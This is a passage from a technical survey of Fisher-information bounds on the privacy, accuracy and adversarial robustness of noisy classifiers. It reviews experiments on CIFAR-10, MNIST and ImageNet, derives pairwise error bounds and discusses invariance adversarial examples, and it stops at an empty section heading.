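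Their second set of experiments measured accuracy and is more informative about prediction. They trained ResNet-18, a standard image classifier, on CIFAR-10, split it after an early, middle or late layer, and added enough noise to fix the average information per pixel. They also tried a modified design that trains with noise, compresses the feature into fewer channels and rewards a high signal-to-noise ratio. Without noise, the classifier is 92.70% accurate.

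| Split | Information per pixel | Accuracy, noise only | Accuracy, modified design |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 0.1 | 10.70% | 74.44% |
| Early | 0.01 | 10.14% | 57.97% |
| Middle | 0.1 | 22.11% | 91.35% |
| Middle | 0.01 | 12.94% | 84.27% |
| Late | 0.1 | 78.48% | 92.35% |
| Late | 0.01 | 33.54% | 87.58% |

Both designs in a row have the same Φ(T|X). At 0.1 per pixel, it is about 307 for the 3,072 pixel values of a CIFAR-10 image. A lower bound on the error rate that depends on the feature only through Φ(T|X) must hold for both designs, so in the third row it cannot exceed 8.65%, the error rate of the modified design. The noise-only network's error rate is 77.89%. Some of that difference may arise because the later layers were not trained on noisy features, and a better predictor might extract more from the same feature. Even so, the table shows that the total sensitivity alone does little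 to determine the error rate.

The modified design was not always more accurate than noise alone. When the language model DistilBert classified the sentiment of film reviews with a late split and an information level of 0.1, accuracy was 90.25% with noise alone and 83.03% with the modified design.

The text experiments also show why discrete inputs are a problem for these guarantees. An attacker can estimate the numerical code of each word and then round to the nearest word in the vocabulary, which removes moderate errors completely. At an information level of 1, an attack on the early split recovered "charming" and "often affecting journey" from a seven-word sentence, but at 0.1 it produced gibberish. The van Trees bound for word choices is zero at every level, so the only evidence comes from the attacks, and a stronger attack might recover more.

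Maeng and colleagues also compared their approach with differential privacy, which limits how well an attacker can use a feature to tell any two inputs apart, however different they are. Both approaches can guarantee a minimum error for unbiased attacks. At a guaranteed error of 0.01 per pixel, the classifier kept 87.52% accuracy with the Fisher information guarantee and 33% with differential privacy. Fisher information did better partly because it is a weaker requirement. It is local, and the designer can calculate it for the actual network and images instead of for the worst possible pair.

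### Finite jumps on image classifiers

In *Guarantees of confidentiality via Hammersley-Chapman-Robbins bounds*, Chaudhuri, Guo and colleagues (2024) tried to get stronger guarantees by using finite changes to the image. They added Gaussian noise to the features just before the final classification layer and searched for image changes that barely alter those features. Any such change gives a valid bound, so the search need not be perfect. They ran it from 25 random starting points per image and kept the largest bounds.

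| Data and network | Accuracy without noise | Accuracy with noise | Their verdict on the bounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, small fully connected network | 97.9% | 95.1% | Significant but ineffective |
| CIFAR-10, small convolutional network | 70% | 50% | Close to a useful guarantee |
| ImageNet, ResNet-18 | 57% | 54% | Useless in practice |
| ImageNet, Swin-T | 64% | 54% | Effectively no guarantee |

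On MNIST the bounds were sizeable, but most pixels are nearly black or nearly white, so an attacker can remove most of the error by rounding each pixel. Rounding makes the attacker's estimate biased, so the bound does not apply to it. On ImageNet the guaranteed errors were so small that images with that much error looked identical to the originals.

The study does not settle how much finite jumps can add, because its jumps were much smaller than the noise in the features. Chaudhuri and colleagues set the change in the feature to between 1/1,000 and 1/200 of the noise's standard deviation. At that size, exp(‖f(x + δ) − f(x)‖²/σ²) − 1 is practically equal to its Cramér-Rao limit, ‖f(x + δ) − f(x)‖²/σ². They found similar results across the sizes they tried, as one would expect if derivatives suffice for all of them. The large gains in the examples above came from jumps that moved the feature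 by about one standard deviation or more.

Each jump also accounts for error along only one direction in the space of images. The full Cramér-Rao bound on the total variance sums the contributions of all directions, and the resized ImageNet images have 24,843. If the feature were equally informative about each direction, the best of 25 small jumps would capture at most 25 of these contributions, or about a thousandth of the total. Networks are far from that uniform case, so the actual loss is unknown, but some of the bound's weakness on ImageNet may come from the calculation.

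A weak lower bound also does not prove that an attack would succeed. Chaudhuri and colleagues show that their inequality permits near-perfect reconstruction from the noisy ImageNet features, but they did not run an attack that achieves it. They recommend combining noise with shorter feature vectors. The ResNet-18 features have 25,088 entries, slightly more than the 24,843 values in the image, so the number of entries alone would not prevent a full reconstruction.

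## What low Fisher information does and does not guarantee against attacks

The bounds so far give the accuracy that a predictor loses when Φ(T|X) is low. They describe the accuracy lost to robustness only if a low Φ(T|X) also makes the predictor hard to attack. Pensia and colleagues support this claim with four lemmas about small changes to typical inputs, but an attacker may make a larger change or start from an unusual input.

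### What the prediction inherits from the feature

If T has low sensitivity, so does any prediction Ŷ computed from it:

Φ(Ŷ|X) ≤ Φ(T|X)

At a fixed input, the score of Ŷ is the average of the score of T over all values of T that lead to the same prediction. Averaging cannot increase a mean square, so Ŷ cannot have more Fisher information about the input than T does. Zamir published this inequality in 1998. If T = aX + Z and Ŷ keeps only the sign of T, the Fisher information at x = 0 falls from a² to 2a²/π, a drop of about 36%.

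The inequality applies to a prediction made from one draw of T. If someone averages n draws for the same input, the averaged feature has sensitivity n·Φ(T|X). With enough draws, the noise averages out and the prediction can be as sensitive as an ordinary network's.

The second lemma concerns random noise. If Z is standard Gaussian noise and δ is small, then

I(X;T) − I(X + √δ·Z; T) ≈ δ·Φ(T|X)/2

For Gaussian X with variance 1 and T = 3X + noise, the sensitivity is 9. With δ = 0.01, the formula predicts a loss of 0.045 nats, and the exact loss is 0.043. The noise of variance δ is added to X after T has been computed, so the lemma measures how much T reveals about the fine detail of the input, not what happens when the network receives a noisy input. Random noise is also much weaker than an attack of the same size. In 784 dimensions, a random perturbation of length r typically moves the input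 by about r/28 along any one direction, while an attacker can put the full length r along the most damaging direction.

### From a small step to a surviving label

The third lemma does concern a deliberate step. It measures the change in the feature's distribution by the Kullback-Leibler divergence D(P‖Q), the average of log(P/Q) under P, which is zero only when the two distributions are the same. Let the input move from x by a distance ε in the direction of a unit vector u, and let F(x) be the Fisher matrix of the feature at x. Expanding the divergence in powers of ε, the first-order term vanishes because the score has mean zero, and the second-order term gives

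D(p(t|x + εu) ‖ p(t|x)) ≈ (ε²/2)·uᵀF(x)u ≤ (ε²/2)·φ(x)

where φ(x), the sensitivity at x, is the trace of F(x).

Both the 2019 preprint and the revised version state this lemma as an equality between the divergence and ε²φ(x)/2, up to smaller terms. The proof establishes only an upper bound, because its last step replaces the score's component along u with the score's full length. The bound can exceed the divergence by a factor as large as the input dimension. If T = X + Z with standard Gaussian noise in each of 784 coordinates, the divergence is exactly ε²/2 in every direction, while φ(x) = 784 and the formula gives 392ε². The two agree when the feature responds to only one direction and the step is along that direction. The upper bound is enough for what Pensia and colleagues do next.

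Their fourth lemma turns the divergence into a statement about labels. Let the classifier report the label that is most probable over the feature's noise, and let the margin at x be the probability of that label minus the probability of the runner-up. The argument has three steps:

1. A change of input can reduce the margin by at most twice the total variation distance between the old and new distributions of T. Total variation distance is the largest difference in the probability that the two distributions give to any event.
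2. Pinsker's inequality limits twice the total variation distance to √(2D), which by the third lemma is at most about ε·√φ(x).
3. The label at x can therefore change only if the margin is at most ε·√φ(x). Since φ(X) averages to Φ(T|X), Markov's inequality limits how often ε·√φ(X) can exceed a given threshold κ.

Together these steps give, for any κ > 0,

P(no step of length up to ε changes the label) ≥ P(margin > κ) − ε²·Φ(T|X)/κ²

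apart from a remainder that shrinks faster than ε². The remainder is uniformly small if the third derivatives of p(t|x) in x are bounded. Suppose 90% of inputs have a margin above 0.5 and the sensitivity is 0.5. For ε = 0.1 the subtracted term is 0.02, so at least about 88% of labels survive.

This guarantee is usually vacuous at the perturbation sizes used for images. An ℓ∞ attack with ε = 8/255 can move a CIFAR-10 image, which has 3,072 pixel values, by a Euclidean distance of 1.74, whose square is 3.0. A margin cannot exceed 1, so the right-hand side is positive only if Φ(T|X) is below 0.33. The most heavily noised features in the CIFAR-10 tests of Maeng and colleagues had an information level of 0.01 per pixel, or about 31 in total. If their pixel scale also runs from 0 to 1, that total is more than 90 times the 0.33 limit.

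### Average sensitivity and the worst direction

Φ(T|X) averages sensitivity over inputs, so it can be low even when a few inputs are very sensitive. It can equal 1, for example, when one input in a hundred has a sensitivity of nearly 100. The margin lemma allows for this because its guarantee covers only a share of inputs, but an attacker who can choose which scan to submit may start from a sensitive one.

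At any input x, φ(x) is at least as large as the largest eigenvalue of F(x), so a low φ(x) limits the effect of very small steps, even in the worst direction. But because Φ(T|X) sums over directions, a designer who uses it to compare two features can choose the more fragile one. For example, the feature T = X + Z in 784 dimensions has a sensitivity of 784, spread evenly, while T = 10·(u·X) + Z has a sensitivity of 100, all along u. A step of 0.1 along u produces a divergence of 0.005 in the first feature and 0.5 in the second, which is 100 times as large.

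The Fisher information penalty Φ(T|X) differs from adversarial training, although Pensia and colleagues call the two objectives identical. The penalty adds up the model's responses to infinitesimal steps in all directions. It never evaluates the model at a perturbed input, whereas adversarial training does.

The binary feature described earlier for the distribution of Tsipras and colleagues has a sensitivity of only 0.037, yet their attack reduces its accuracy from 99.8% to about 0.2%. This is consistent with the lemmas, because the attack has a Euclidean length of 6, so ε²·Φ(T|X) is 1.3, which is too large for the lemmas to give any guarantee.

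### Why a confident prediction can look robust

For a one-dimensional input x, the same kind of binary feature equals +1 with probability q(x) = 1/(1 + exp(−wx)). For every positive w, the more probable label is the sign of x, so an attacker who starts at x = 1 must move the input by more than 1 to change the label. The table shows a step of 1.1, which takes the input to −0.1 and changes the label in every row.

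| w | Sensitivity at x = 1 | Predicted divergence | True divergence | Probability of +1 after the step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.0025 | 0.0015 | 0.0015 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.12 | 0.15 | 0.48 |
| 3 | 0.41 | 0.25 | 1.09 | 0.43 |
| 10 | 0.0045 | 0.0027 | 6.73 | 0.27 |

At w = 10 the prediction is too low by a factor of about 2,500. The feature equals +1 with probability 0.99995 at x = 1, so a tiny step has almost no effect. The sensitivity rises to 25 at x = 0, but the derivative at x = 1 does not reflect this. Without its remainder term, the margin lemma would limit the drop in the margin at x = 1 to at most 0.07, but the margin actually falls from nearly 1 to −0.46.

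The sensitivity here is w²·q(1 − q), the squared slope times a measure of uncertainty, so it is low when the slope is small or the prediction is confident. Only a small slope keeps the output stable when the input changes by a large amount. Pensia and colleagues observe that their penalty encourages confident predictions as well as small weights. If the inputs sit in two tight clusters at −1 and 1, increasing w from 3 to 10 lowers both the prediction error and the penalty, but the distance to the decision boundary stays the same.

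*Measuring Model Robustness via Fisher Information* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes inputs with highly confident predictions as lying in a stable and robust region. The last row of the table is a counterexample. High confidence can also make a model look more robust in tests than it is. At w = 10 and x = 1, the slope of the log probability of the correct label is only 0.00045, so an attack that follows this slope may stall even though a successful perturbation exists.

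### When a limit on sensitivity does give a guarantee

The logistic example also suggests a stronger condition that works, which is to limit the sensitivity in every direction at every input the attacker can reach. Suppose the largest eigenvalue of F(x) is at most K at all these inputs. Then a step of size ε changes the output distribution by a Fisher-Rao distance of at most ε·√K. This distance is the length of the shortest path between two distributions when Fisher information measures the length of each small piece. The bound has no remainder term and holds for large steps as well as small ones.

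For a binary output with probability 1/(1 + exp(−h)), Picot, Messina and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Robustness via Fisher-Rao Regularization*, derive the distance between the outputs at h and h′:

2·|arctan(exp(h′/2)) − arctan(exp(h/2))|

The largest possible distance is π, from complete certainty of one label to complete certainty of the other. The distance from certainty to a tie is π/2. A label is safe if ε·√K is smaller than the distance from the current output to a tie.

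In the logistic example, K = w²/4. At x = 1 with w = 1, the distance to a tie is 0.48, so the label is safe for any step below 0.96, close to the true limit of 1. At w = 10, the distance to a tie rises to 1.56, but K rises to 25, so the guarantee covers only steps below 0.31. The more confident model now gets the weaker guarantee because K reflects the steep part of the curve.

Robustness of this kind does have a price in squared error. Since uᵀFu cannot exceed K, the earlier bound for prediction implies

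mmse(Y|T) − mmse(Y|X) ≥ c²/(K + uᵀJu)

where c is the average slope of the expected target along u. A low K is sufficient for robustness but not necessary, so the inequality does not put a price on robustness achieved in some other way.

### The experiments of 2019

Pensia and colleagues tested their penalty first on the two classes in the plane described earlier, centred at (1, 1) and (−1, −1), with variances of 2 and 0.2 in the two coordinates. For the classifier that reports the sign of w·x, the accuracy under a Euclidean attack of size ε is

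P( Z ≥ (ε‖w‖ − w₁ − w₂)/√(2w₁² + 0.2w₂²) )

where Z is standard Gaussian. Their printed formula has the sum of absolute weights, |w₁| + |w₂|, in place of the Euclidean length ‖w‖. That version is correct for an ℓ∞ attack, and at ε = 1.1 it would put every classifier with positive weights below 50%.

The table uses the Euclidean length. For each limit on sensitivity, w points in the best direction for predicting the class from T = w·X + Z. The middle columns are for a classifier that sees one draw of T. The last two are for a classifier that averages over many draws, which leaves the sign of w·x.

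| Sensitivity | Angle of w | One draw, no attack | One draw, ε = 1.1 | Averaged, no attack | Averaged, ε = 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 84° | 99.0% | 49.5% | 99.0% | 49.5% |
| 10 | 82° | 97.4% | 52.2% | 99.0% | 52.6% |
| 1 | 68° | 86.0% | 56.6% | 97.4% | 61.7% |
| 0.1 | 50° | 66.5% | 53.7% | 92.5% | 62.4% |

When w is at 84°, many points lie close to the decision boundary. Turning w towards 45° increases the distance between the class centres along w. For one draw, accuracy under attack rises and then falls as the limit tightens, which is the pattern Pensia and colleagues report.

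At a sensitivity of 1, averaging over many draws of the noise improves accuracy both with and without the attack. So the penalty helps by selecting a better direction, and the noise that makes Φ(T|X) finite only lowers accuracy. But the averaged classifier no longer has a sensitivity of 1, so the lower bound on error at that sensitivity does not apply to it. No linear classifier does much better under this attack, and the highest accuracy is 63.0%, at an angle of 58°.

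The second set of experiments used MNIST digits. A network produced the means and variances of ten Gaussian features, and training added a penalty, β times an estimate of Φ(T|X), to the usual classification loss. The attack was the fast gradient sign method, which changes every pixel by ε in one step, in the direction that increases the loss. With ε = 0.1 and ten random starts per image, a one-layer network trained without the penalty had 14.31% accuracy under attack, and a network with two hidden layers had 2.6%.

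For the one-layer network, increasing β raised accuracy under attack and lowered it on unchanged images. For the deeper network, accuracy under attack rose at first, then fell once the penalty became too strong. The plots' vertical axes stop at about 2.5 times the baseline for the one-layer network and 10 times for the deeper one, which suggests that accuracy under attack never went much above 36% and 26%, respectively. When the one-layer network was trained with a penalty on I(X;T) instead, its best accuracy under attack was 8%, so compressing the feature did not have the same effect.

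These results are from early in the field and are weak evidence of robustness. A single-step attack misses perturbations that a longer search would find. Pensia and colleagues also tried projected gradient descent (PGD), which takes many small steps and stays within the permitted distance. PGD reduced the deeper network's accuracy further, although the relative benefit of the penalty followed the same trend. They say that stronger attacks defeated the classifier, but give no accuracy figures for those attacks.

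A convincing test would use an adaptive attack, designed with full knowledge of the defence. For this network, the attacker would average gradients over many draws of the noise and use the scores before they become probabilities, so that high confidence does not hide the gradient. The experiment did part of this by averaging each prediction over 12 draws, partly to give the attacker a consistent gradient. The averaging also gave each prediction access to 12 times the sensitivity that the penalty measured.

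### Penalising the change over a whole step

Picot and colleagues avoid relying on local sensitivity by penalising the change in the model's output over the full distance ε. Their method, FIRE, adds to the classification loss a multiple λ of the squared Fisher-Rao distance between the model's outputs on the original image and on the worst perturbed image. In the logistic example with w = 10, the step from 1 to −0.1 has a Fisher-Rao distance of 2.04, so the squared distance is 4.2. Estimating the squared distance from the sensitivity at x = 1 would give 0.0055.

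The method is a form of adversarial training based on TRADES, which penalises the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the model's outputs on clean and perturbed inputs. For logistic regression on Gaussian data, Picot and colleagues prove that varying the penalty weight λ reaches every optimal combination of accuracy and robustness, and that competing methods do not. When λ is very large, the output barely depends on the input and accuracy collapses, as one would expect from the van Trees bound.

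On standard image benchmarks, the reported accuracy under attack is up to about 2% higher with the Fisher-based penalty than with the Kullback-Leibler penalty. Compared with the best existing methods, the reported gains are up to 1% both with and without an attack, along with 20% less training time. The competing methods also search for harmful perturbations during training, so these modest gains reflect the choice of distance and are little evidence of how much protection Fisher information provides without that search. The penalty also depends on the search, because a harmful perturbation that the search misses adds nothing to the loss.

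### Fisher information as a robustness score

One could also use Fisher information to measure the robustness of a finished model. Zhang and colleagues treat the predicted label as the random feature, with the probabilities the network assigns, and compute the largest eigenvalue of F(x). They propose its average over images as a robustness score that does not depend on any particular attack. A lower score is meant to indicate a more robust model.

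The largest eigenvalue suits this purpose better than Φ(T|X) because it reflects the worst direction. However, it is still local and averaged over images, and it still falls when the model becomes more confident. Their main text also bounds it by the largest value of p(1 − p) over the labels, times the squared norm of the network's slopes. This bound can fail. With two labels, the correct version needs a factor of 2, which their appendix includes.

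Their experiments used 500 images and attacked them with 20-step PGD and with Carlini-Wagner (CW), which looks for a perturbation by a different optimisation. Both attacks used ε = 8/255. The table shows four networks on CIFAR-10, all adversarially trained with CW.

| Network | Fisher score | CW success | PGD success |
|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet121 | 2.18 | 54.55% | 94.81% |
| ResNet18 | 0.77 | 22.97% | 89.19% |
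| ViT-B-16 | 0.61 | 39.39% | 96.97% |
| VGG16 | 0.09 | 14.29% | 55.95% |

Four networks are too few to establish the strong correlation between score and vulnerability that Zhang and colleagues describe. VGG16 has the lowest score and the fewest successful attacks, but ViT-B-16 has a lower score than ResNet18 and is easier to attack by both methods. PGD also succeeds against VGG16 more than half the time, so a low score does not mean that a model is safe.

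Adversarial training of ResNet18 with CW reduced its Fisher score by 65.55% and the success rate of CW by 68.39%, but it reduced the success rate of PGD by only 12.67%, to 86.67%. The authors attribute the difference to testing with an attack that the network had not trained against. A score that is independent of the attack should have shown that the network was still vulnerable, but the Fisher score fell by about as much as the success rate of CW, the attack used in training.

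Comparisons across data sets fail in a similar way. A lower score should mean a more robust model. ResNet18 scores 1.11 on ImageNet and 5.95 on medical images, but the CW attack succeeds on 95.24% of the ImageNet images and 37.08% of the medical images.

A second version of the score averages the reciprocal of the largest eigenvalue, so a higher score means more robust. It is 97,685.6 for VGG16 and between 5 and 125 for the other three networks. A few very confident predictions probably explain VGG16's score. In the logistic example with w = 10, the reciprocal is 220 at x = 1 and nearly 5 million at x = 2, although the second input is only twice as far from the boundary.

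Confidence also causes problems in other uses of the score. *Fisher-Rao Sensitivity for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Deep Neural Networks* (Nguyen, Bertrand and colleagues, 2026) uses the trace of a Fisher matrix to flag inputs unlike the training data, since such inputs tend to have higher sensitivity. The paper relates the trace to a product of feature magnitude and output uncertainty, and extends the method because of that product's limitations.

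## Telling two nearby inputs apart

When there is a gap between the classes, the van Trees inequality does not show that low sensitivity reduces accuracy. If the sensitivity limit also holds inside the gap, a more direct argument gives a lower bound on the share of wrong labels, and this bound can be positive.

Take two scans, x₀ of a benign tumour and x₁ of a malignant one, at distance r from each other. A classifier receives one draw of the feature T from one of the two scans, each with probability ½, and has to name the class. Let u be the unit vector pointing from x₀ to x₁, and let I(s) = uᵀF(x₀ + su)u be the Fisher information of the feature along this line at distance s from x₀. If I(s) never exceeds L, and r√L is at most π, then

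error rate ≥ ½(1 − sin(r√L/2))

### From sensitivity to an angle

At the input x₀ + su, the feature has density pₛ(t). The square root of this density can be treated as a vector with one entry for each value of t. The density integrates to 1, so the vector has length 1 and its tip lies on the unit sphere. *Stochastic time-evolution, information geometry and the Cramér-Rao bound* (Ito and Dechant, 2018) uses the same picture for physical systems that change over time.

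As the input moves from x₀ to x₁, the tip moves along the sphere. Its velocity is

∂√pₛ/∂s = ½·√pₛ·∂(log pₛ)/∂s

Squaring this and integrating over t gives I(s)/4, so the speed is √I(s)/2, which is at most √L/2. The path therefore has length at most r√L/2.

The angle θ between the two end vectors satisfies cos θ = ∫√(p₀·pᵣ) dt. The shortest route between two points on a sphere is an arc of a great circle, and on a sphere of radius 1 the length of that arc equals the angle. So θ is at most r√L/2. The angle also cannot exceed π/2, because square roots of densities are never negative, and it equals π/2 only when the two densities do not overlap.

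The last step turns the angle into an error rate. The best classifier picks the scan under which the observed T has the higher density, and it errs with probability ½(1 − V), where V = ½∫|p₀ − pᵣ| dt is the total variation distance. Since |p₀ − pᵣ| is the product of |√p₀ − √pᵣ| and √p₀ + √pᵣ, the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality gives

V ≤ ½·√(2 − 2cos θ)·√(2 + 2cos θ) = sin θ

*A New Family of Bounded Divergence Measures and Application to Signal Detection* (2012) credits this limit on the error rate to a 1967 paper by Kailath. Combining this limit with θ ≤ r√L/2 proves the bound.

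Some proofs, including the one in *Bias-Corrected Subspace Intersection* (2026), use the straight-line distance between the two tips instead of the angle. This shortens the proof and gives the bound ½(1 − r√L/2), which is 0.25 instead of 0.26 at r√L = 1 and already zero at r√L = 2.

If one class has probability π₁ and the other 1 − π₁, the same steps show that the error rate is at least ½(1 − √(1 − 4π₁(1 − π₁)·cos²(r√L/2))). If 10% of scans are malignant and r√L = 1, this lower bound is 7.5%, while calling every scan benign gives an error rate of 10%.

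### The Gaussian feature and the feature that attains the bound

Let T = a·(u·X) + Z with Z standard Gaussian. The information along the line is a² everywhere, so L = a². The two densities of T are unit-variance Gaussians with means r√L apart, so the best classifier errs with probability P(Z > r√L/2). The third column of the table uses the true angle θ between the two Gaussians, which satisfies cos θ = exp(−r²L/8).

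| r√L | Path bound | Bound from the true angle | Exact error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.260 | 0.265 | 0.309 |
| 2 | 0.079 | 0.102 | 0.159 |
| π | 0 | 0.022 | 0.058 |

The speed limit loses nothing here, because the Fisher information equals L along the whole line. The second and third columns differ because shifting the mean does not follow the shortest route between two Gaussians. Mielke (2025), in *Some notes on the Hellinger distance and various Fisher-Rao distances*, points out that a path within a family of densities is as short as possible only if the shortest route stays in the family. Here that route passes through densities that are not Gaussian. The rest of the loss, the larger part in every row, comes from the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality. That step is exact only if the ratio of the two densities is always either some number k or 1/k, but for Gaussians the ratio takes every positive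 value.

A binary feature avoids both losses. Let s be the position on the line, measured from the midpoint between the scans, and let T = 1 with probability ½(1 + sin(s√L)). The feature's Fisher information is L at every point, and its error rate is exactly ½(1 − sin(r√L/2)), which is zero at r√L = π. So no better bound can be proved from L alone.

The bound can be improved if the noise is known to be Gaussian, even when f is nonlinear. If T = f(X) + σZ, the two values of f are at most σr√L apart, so the exact Gaussian error in the last column is a lower bound for every such feature, and it never reaches zero.

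Neither version requires the inputs to have a smooth density. The van Trees bound is zero for the earlier example, where the input is −1 or 1. In that example, the feature T = 0.5X + Z has r√L = 1, so the path bound on the error rate is 0.260.

### When robustness is cheap

r√L is the ratio of the distance between the classes, r, to 1/√L, the distance over which the feature can change appreciably. A feature can tell the two scans apart without error only if L ≥ π²/r². The minimum L is about 0.1 for scans at distance 10 and about 1,000 for scans at distance 0.1.

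By the Fisher-Rao guarantee for binary outputs, a label predicted with certainty is safe for any step shorter than π/(2√L). When L = π²/r², this distance is r/2, halfway to the other scan. No classifier that labels both scans correctly can protect both of them any further. Robustness up to that distance does not reduce accuracy on this pair. Protecting a label predicted with certainty over the full distance r would require L to be a quarter as large, and one draw of the feature would then give the wrong class at least 14.6% of the time.

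### The largest sensitivity and the average

L is the largest value of I(s) anywhere on the line, including stretches where no inputs occur. Φ(T|X) excludes those stretches, so it does not bound the error rate for a pair of inputs.

The proof requires only the length of the path, which is half the integral of √I(s), rather than the maximum. *Pair-Dependent Judge Errors Change the Minimax Rate of Semantic Entropy* (2026) states the result in terms of this length. *Rarity Determines Minimax Rates of Semantic Entropy From Weak Pairwise Judgments* (2026) instead uses the integral of I(s), which replaces L with the average information along the line.

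For the logistic feature with w = 10 and inputs −1 and 1, the largest information is 25, at the midpoint. This gives r√L = 10, which is above π, so the bound is vacuous. The average information along the line is 5, which lowers this value to 4.5, still too large for a useful bound. The integral of √I(s) is 3.115, just below π, and gives an error rate of at least 0.0000454. This bound equals the exact error because a binary feature always moves along a great circle and the two inputs are symmetric.

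### Pairing two classes

Real classes contain many inputs. Suppose they are equally common, and pair each benign scan with a malignant one, so that every scan belongs to one pair. Now tell the classifier which pair the scan came from. This extra information can only help, so the classifier's error rate without it is at least the average of the error rates for the separate pairs:

error rate ≥ ½(1 − E[sin(R√L/2)])

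Here R is the distance between the two members of a random pair, L is an upper bound on the information along every line connecting a pair, and the sine is replaced by 1 when R√L exceeds π. For continuous distributions, a pairing is a joint distribution of one benign and one malignant scan.

Every pairing gives a valid bound, and the best pairing makes the average of the sine as small as possible. Finding it is an optimal transport problem, which means matching one distribution to another so that an average over the matched pairs is as small as possible. A simpler bound uses only the average distance, E[R]. The sine curve bends downwards over this range, so the average of the sine is at most the sine of the average, and replacing R with E[R] in the formula still gives a valid bound.

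The earlier example, where the label has a sharp threshold at zero and T = aX + Z, shows how much pairing adds when each x is paired with −x.

| a | van Trees bound | Pairing bound | Best error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.080 | 0.202 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 0.016 | 0.075 | 0.10 |
| 10 | 0.0016 | 0.023 | 0.032 |

The pairing bound falls like 1/a, as the true error rate does. It is slightly higher than the true mmse(Y|T) in each row, so no lower bound on squared error, however well weighted, could match it. Revealing the pair does not weaken the bound in this example, because the best rule for every pair is to predict 1 when T > 0. The remaining gap between the bound and the true error rate comes from the sine.

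*Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness from Optimal Transport* (Bhagoji, Cullina and Mittal, 2019) had already used pairing to bound accuracy under attack. If two inputs of different classes are at most 2ε apart, an attacker can move both to the same point, where any classifier gets at least one of them wrong. The lowest possible error under attack is therefore half the largest share of inputs that can be paired this way. *Classifier-independent Lower-Bounds for Adversarial Robustness* (Dohmatob, 2020) derives similar results in the same way. In these bounds, a pair contributes an error of ½ if its inputs are at most 2ε apart, and nothing otherwise. If L is just low enough to protect a label predicted with certainty over the distance ε, the path bound for a pair also reaches zero at 2ε, but it falls gradually from ½ as the distance grows. The path bound is lower because it concerns unchanged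 inputs.

Bhagoji and colleagues computed their minimum for two classes in each of three image collections, with 2,000 training images per class and attacks of Euclidean length at most ε. Adversarially trained networks did worse than the minimum, and the gap grew with ε. Training stopped converging above ε = 3.8 on MNIST, 4.8 on Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing) and 1.5 on CIFAR-10. Part of the gap may come from the sample size, since a larger sample would contain closer pairs, which would tend to raise the minimum.

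### Too little sensitivity

All these bounds take the labels of the data as given and account only for errors from confusing inputs that occur in the data. A model can also be insensitive to a change that alters the true label, and the test set may contain no example of such a change. In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) call the changed input an invariance adversarial example, meaning one that the model still labels as it did the original even though people label it differently.

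They made these examples from MNIST digits. An algorithm found the closest training image of another class, allowing small rotations and shifts, and altered the original to look more like it, up to a set limit. One of the researchers also edited 50 digits by hand for each type of limit. Forty people then labelled the results, mixed with unmodified digits, and a change counted as successful if at least 70% of them agreed on a new label. With each pixel allowed to change by up to 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1, the algorithm succeeded on 37% of digits and the hand edits on 88%. With a limit of 0.3, the rates were 21% and 26%.

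They then compared several models with the new human labels, using only images whose label had changed. At 0.4, an ordinary network agreed with people on 51% of these images and the robust models on 8% to 27%. At 0.3, the ordinary network agreed on 33% and the robust models on 0% to 19%. These percentages come from small sets of images, and some of the models were built for smaller changes or other kinds of change. A further test avoids the second problem by using a model with a proof that it classifies at least 87% of test digits correctly under any change of up to 0.4 per pixel. On the hand-edited digits, this model agreed with people only 12% of the time. The proof is correct, but it assumes that no change of that size alters the label.

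This result also weakens the argument by Yang and colleagues, based on distances between images, that robustness is possible without reducing accuracy. The closest MNIST training images of different classes are 0.737 apart, yet a change of 0.4 was usually enough to turn one digit into another. MNIST digits are centred and cleaned up, so the classes are further apart in the data set than they are among all the images people would recognise as digits. For many digits, a classifier therefore cannot protect both the original and its edited version against changes larger than 0.2.

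Tramèr and colleagues illustrate why such a model can still score well. In their artificial task, one coordinate, equal to ±½, determines the true label. After the data is cleaned, a second coordinate, equal to ±1, nearly always matches the label. A classifier that uses only the second coordinate withstands changes of up to 0.99, although a change slightly above 0.5 reverses the true label. Training on rotated and shifted digits made their MNIST models agree with people more often, but the models trained against large perturbations still did worse than an ordinary network.

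For photographs, it is difficult to use one distance for every kind of change. Tramèr and colleagues replaced a goldfinch in an ImageNet photograph with a pineapple, a change of Euclidean length 19, while random noise of the same length was imperceptible. A model that ignores every change of that size does not respond to the pineapple either. The path bound depends only on the information along lines that join different classes, so a feature can ignore the noise without losing accuracy if it responds to the pineapple. But choosing which directions to ignore is hard. Tramèr and colleagues prove that constructing a distance that always ranks images of the same class as closer than images of different classes is as hard as solving the classification task.

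Later work reduced the problem on MNIST. In *On the Effect of Adversarial Training Against Invariance-based Adversarial Examples*, Rauter, Nocker and colleagues (2023) trained one small network in several ways and tested it on 100 hand-made invariance examples and 100 ordinary attacks with ε = 0.3.

| Training | Unchanged digits | Ordinary attacks | Invariance examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 99.9% | 0.0% | 80.0% |
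| Ordinary attacks only | 96.2% | 88.9% | 57.9% |
| Both at once | 96.0% | 79.0% | 71.0% |

Training on both at once recovered more than half of the lost accuracy on invariance examples, but lowered accuracy against ordinary attacks by about 10 points. It also needed human labels for 500 altered digits. When Rauter and colleagues retrained the standard network with the algorithm's labels instead, its accuracy on unchanged digits fell to 7.9%.

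Balasubramanian, Sriramanan and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring Geometry of Blind Spots in Vision Models*, looked for the same failure on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. Their method starts from one photograph and moves towards another, removing at each step the part of the move that would change the model's confidence. Starting from a goose, it reached an image that people see as a terrier but that a ResNet-50 network still labels a goose with high confidence. The method worked on both ordinary and adversarially trained networks, and confidence stayed high along the straight line back to the goose. An image that looks just like the terrier but gets the label "goose" is also an ordinary adversarial example for the terrier, so the result for undefended networks partly reflects their known vulnerability to small perturbations. The result is more informative for adversarially trained networks, because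 their regions of unwarranted confidence extended well beyond the perturbations used in training.

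## Bounds for predictors that add no noise

Most deployed classifiers add no noise, which reduces the van Trees bound to zero. Researchers have therefore looked for limits based on how much the prediction changes when the input moves, how much accuracy changes when the data distribution shifts, and how steep the loss is.

### Adding the two risks

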